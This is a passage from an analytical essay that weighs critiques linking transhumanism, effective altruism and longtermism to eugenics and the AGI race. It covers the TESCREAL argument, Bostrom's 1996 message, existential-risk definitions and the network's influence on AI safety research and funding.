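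Gleiberman (2023) gave a less charitable explanation in *Effective Altruism*, calling effective altruism a "Trojan horse" for transhumanism. She relied heavily on the movement's documents. In a 2002 strategy paper, the sociologist James Hughes urged transhumanists to reject their elitist, anarcho-capitalist roots and support government action to make new technologies safe and fairly distributed. That year, the Singularity Institute asked potential donors whether a small gift could do more good anywhere else. Aubrey de Grey, who campaigned for a cure for ageing, argued in 2006 that a cure would add more healthy years than feeding the starving.

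These documents show that several years before effective altruism had a name, transhumanists were comparing charities by how much good they did. They also show that some transhumanists thought carefully about how to look respectable, but not that the concern about risk was a disguise. Yudkowsky ended up demanding a worldwide ban on building AI, which would be odd if he had talked about danger only to get it built.

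### Gebru and Torres on eugenics

The best-known criticism came from Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist, and Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies bias in algorithms. In a 2024 paper in *First Monday*, they grouped seven movements under the acronym TESCREAL, which stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Singularitarians expect an intelligence explosion. Modern cosmists hope that minds will spread through space and re-engineer the universe. Rationalism here means the community that grew up around Yudkowsky's writing on how to think better.

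Their argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Early eugenicists tried to improve the population over many generations by controlling who had children.
2. Some of them developed transhumanism by asking why people should stop at the best possible human and not create something superior.
3. From the 1990s, genetic engineering and other technologies made it seem possible to change people within a single generation. Gebru and Torres call this a second wave of eugenics.
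4. The seven movements grew out of transhumanism or became closely linked to it. They share members, wealthy donors, hopes of utopia, fears of apocalypse and a preoccupation with IQ.
5. These movements drive the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), so that race has its roots in eugenics.

Jaiswal (2025) reports in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary of Gebru and Torres's paper, that the two drew on writings by leading figures, investigative reports on money and organisations, and other scholars' histories of eugenics and transhumanism. They acknowledged that not everyone who works on AGI holds the views the paper describes. In a discussion published by Truthdig as *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Torres explained that the paper needed an acronym because listing each person's affiliations had made it unmanageable. Torres gave the example of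 Bostrom, a transhumanist who had taken part in the Extropian movement, had close ties to rationalists and effective altruists, and helped to found longtermism.

*The TESCREAL Bundle*, a web page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, concludes that racism, sexism and contempt for disabled people remain widespread in the movement to build AGI. Gebru and Torres also argued that nobody can properly test a system meant to do everything, because nobody can specify what it should and should not do. They wanted developers to build systems for well-defined purposes.

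The historical evidence is strongest for the second step. Julian Huxley was president of the Eugenics Society, and Haldane also supported a limited form of eugenics. Bell and Taillandier note, however, that Haldane criticised mainstream eugenicists for using outdated biology to make inequality seem natural.

The last step is much weaker. Gebru found a direct connection in the work of Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher and cosmist who helped popularise the term AGI, but he was one of many people who wanted to build intelligent machines. Turing, von Neumann and Good did not need Huxley's transhumanism to imagine machines that surpassed people, and Good's argument for an intelligence explosion does not mention human breeding. The seven movements may have helped bring money and staff to AGI without being the source of the idea.

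### The 1996 message and a passage from 2002

Critics often cite a message that Bostrom sent to the Extropians list in 1996, when he was a 23-year-old student, as evidence for the link to eugenics. He wrote that black people were less intelligent than white people, as an example of a blunt statement that he liked and thought true. He also used a racial slur when describing how others would interpret it. By his own account, he apologised within 24 hours.

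In January 2023 Bostrom published the message with a new apology, after hearing that someone was searching the list's archive for embarrassing material. He repudiated the message, said it did not represent his views then or now, and called his use of the slur repulsive. He also said he did not support eugenics as people commonly understand the term. He said he was not an expert on whether genes contribute to differences in ability between groups, and would leave the question to others. Some critics thought he should have rejected the claim that they do outright.

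The University of Oxford condemned the views in the message in the strongest terms and opened an investigation. According to an update on Bostrom's website, the university told him in August 2023 that it did not consider him a racist and thought his apology was sincere. The message cannot have caused the university's hiring freeze at his institute, which began in 2020.

The passage on "dysgenic" pressures in *Existential Risks* is a separate matter. Bostrom suggested there that advanced civilisation might depend on having enough intellectually talented people. He said that in some places people with greater intellectual achievements seemed to have fewer children, and that over a very long time humanity might become more fertile but less intelligent. He then gave several reasons not to worry much:

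- IQ scores had risen dramatically over the past century, although researchers had not settled how far this reflected real gains in ability.
- Genetic engineering would soon let parents choose genes associated with intelligence, health and long life.
- Natural genetic change was so slow that other developments would probably make the question irrelevant.

As a rough estimate, if differences in fertility lowered average IQ by half a point per generation, the loss over a century would be about two points. By comparison, measured scores in many countries rose by about 30 points during the twentieth century.

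"Dysgenic" was a eugenicists' word, and one of Bostrom's answers to this old eugenic worry was genetic selection by parents. But the passage does not mention race or propose limits on who may have children. It is reasonable evidence that he inherited some of his questions from eugenics, but it does little to show that he wanted eugenic policies.

The 1996 message is stronger evidence of prejudice, at least in what one central figure was willing to write at 23. It does not show how common such attitudes were. Neither do the other offensive statements that Gebru and Torres collected, because a collection of the worst examples does not show how many people agreed with them. Someone could find out by taking a random sample of the list's archived discussions about race or intelligence and recording how members replied.

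### Shared members, origins and coercion

In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan objected that Torres confuses the assumptions behind a debate with the beliefs of everyone in it. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks delay will cost lives. Both assume that AI is one of the most important technologies and that the future will soon become very strange. Brennan compared them to Republicans and Democrats, who would seem very alike to a medieval peasant because both support elections and free speech. An effective altruist can also worry about AI without wanting to live forever or settle other galaxies.

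Bostrom's links to most of the seven movements show that the groups overlap, but they don't establish that the groups agree or form a single ideology, as has been claimed. Transhumanists disagree even among themselves. *Up/Down Politics and Techno-Human Relations* notes that Bostrom and Kurzweil contradict some of Max More's central principles.

Torres answers that accelerationists and "doomers" want much the same future and differ mainly over how likely AGI is to kill everyone. They may share the same hopes, but their disagreement about the risk leads one side to build AGI and the other to try to ban it. The acronym is therefore more useful for describing what these people want than for predicting what they will do.

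The origin of an idea also does not determine whether it is true. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", developed the statistical concept of correlation while studying heredity. Ronald Fisher, another eugenicist, founded much of modern statistics. A doctor who uses their methods to test a vaccine is not supporting eugenics. By the same reasoning, Huxley's opinions have no bearing on whether a superintelligent machine would be dangerous. Gebru and Torres's argument about testing does not depend on the history of eugenics either.

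History is useful for finding values that people have inherited without examining them. Someone who assumes that greater intelligence is the most important improvement in a person may have taken the idea from a tradition that ranked people by intelligence. She can still hold that view, but she should have to defend it.

Supporters of liberal enhancement also point out that letting parents choose is very different from sterilising people by force. Torres accepts that people distinguish "liberal" from authoritarian eugenics, but argues that a liberal programme would restrict freedom in practice. Competition between parents could have that effect. Bostrom also wanted governments to subsidise enhancements they considered beneficial and ban harmful ones, so officials would have to decide which traits were worth having. That power deserves suspicion, but it is much smaller than the power to decide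 who may have children.

### Too transhumanist or not enough

In "Democratising Risk" (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp criticised existential risk research from inside the field. Cremer had worked at Bostrom's institute, and Kemp at a similar centre in Cambridge. They argued that the leading approach mixed the study of catastrophes with a particular view of a good future. They called this approach "techno-utopian" because it combined transhumanism, longtermism and a form of utilitarianism that values creating as much welfare as possible. They thought few people shared this view, and that it could justify dangerous measures on everyone else's behalf.

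The definition of existential catastrophe can determine whether a policy appears to raise or lower the risk. Suppose that without a permanent ban on advanced AI, humanity has a 10 per cent chance of extinction and a 90 per cent chance of a flourishing posthuman future. A ban would lower the chance of extinction to 2 per cent but would otherwise keep people much as they are forever. If researchers count only extinctions, the ban removes four-fifths of the risk. Under Bostrom's 2002 definition, which also counts the permanent loss of that posthuman future, the ban raises the risk from 10 per cent to 100 per cent.

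Cremer and Kemp wanted researchers to study extinction and global catastrophe separately from the question of which kinds of society are best. This is good advice, and researchers can follow it without giving up much. Sandberg and Bostrom had already counted extinction separately in their 2008 survey.

In *Endgame Philosophy*, Schuster and Woods (2021) raised the related complaint that Bostrom had made his subject look neglected by defining it narrowly and ignoring what scholars, activists and Indigenous peoples knew about surviving catastrophe. Bostrom had written that a database contained 900 papers on dung beetles but fewer than 50 on human extinction. When they did a similar search in March 2020, they found 2,103 papers on dung beetles, 100 on human extinction and 7,166 on genocide. They were less fair about his category of "endurable" disasters, since he had said explicitly that calling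 a disaster endurable did not make it acceptable.

The sociologist Steve Fuller had the opposite complaint. In an article for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), which Bostrom had co-founded, he called Bostrom's idea of existential risk rather "un-transhumanist" because it treated risk as a threat, not an opportunity. He preferred the attitude of Herman Kahn, a Cold War strategist who asked how people might adapt to life after a nuclear war. Preparing for attack had also helped produce the internet. Fuller wondered why Bostrom imagined humans and superintelligent machines as separate groups when people might merge with machines and come to value different things.

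Fuller's approach makes sense for disasters that leave survivors, but people cannot adapt to one that kills everyone. He thought a catastrophe was much more likely to kill a large part of humanity than all of it. He also conceded that those who died, or who had formed their values before the change, might not consider it a success.

*The Politics and Ethics of Transhumanism* similarly observes that a study finding that the dangers outweigh the benefits would seem to go against transhumanism. By that standard, Yudkowsky's call for a ban puts him outside the movement, although Gebru and Torres place him near its centre.

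### What the network changed

The evidence for personal influence is good. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg met Peter Thiel through the 2010 Singularity Summit, and he became one of DeepMind's first investors. In February 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have been teasing Yudkowsky, a critic who now wants to stop both companies, but the link between the Summit and DeepMind's funding does not depend on Altman's post.

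Concepts are harder to trace because several people can have the same idea independently. In *The History of AI Rights Research*, Harris (2022) found that AI rights researchers often seemed unaware of one another. He treated transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism as one stream among about a dozen. He also searched 270 publications for particular names and phrases, and found Isaac Asimov in 26 per cent of them. A mention does not prove influence, but it is better evidence than a similarity between two ideas.

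People outside the network had also thought about dangerous machines. In 1960 Norbert Wiener, a mathematician who founded the study of control and communication in machines and animals, compared intelligent machines to slaves. Harris quotes him as saying that an owner wants a slave to be both intelligent and obedient, but that a more intelligent slave will insist more on doing things his own way. In another article that year, Wiener warned that people should be sure the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really want. This warning, published five years before Good's paper on ultraintelligent machines, is close to what researchers now call the alignment problem. In 1995 Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard AI textbook included a section on what would happen if the field succeeded.

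Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. One of his main reasons for concern was that many copies of a digital network can learn different things and share them almost instantly. Bostrom had made a similar point in 1998, but Hinton said he had reached it through his own work on computers that use less energy.

AI safety research also came from engineers. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, reviewed 383 papers and sorted the risks they addressed into eight types. The most common was poor performance on noisy or unusual data, an old concern in engineering. The least common, undesirable behaviour, included work on corrigibility, the term researchers at MIRI and Bostrom's institute introduced for an AI's tendency to let people correct it or turn it off. The review understates the network's contribution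 because it covered mainly peer-reviewed work found by November 2023 and left out forums such as LessWrong, where much of the network published. It still shows that much safety research can proceed without the network's ideas.

The early writers' clearest conceptual influence is the term "existential risk", because later writers such as Ord adapted Bostrom's definition of it. But in May 2023 Hinton, Hassabis, Altman, Amodei and hundreds of others signed a one-sentence statement that called for reducing the risk of *extinction* from AI. People could sign it without accepting that remaining human would be a catastrophe. The most widely shared version of the concern therefore no longer included the transhumanist part that Cremer and Kemp objected to.

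Influence on priorities is the hardest to establish. Bell and Taillandier cite more than $300 million of spending on AI safety since 2015 and connect it partly to Bostrom's work. The money gave many people jobs in the field, but governments began to follow AI closely only after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. By then the network had trained researchers and written proposals, which probably affected what officials read and whom they invited to meetings. It is much less clear that governments would have ignored AI without the network.

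Nanotechnology provides a rough comparison. Many of the same people warned about its dangers for two decades, but governments made no serious plans for molecular assemblers.
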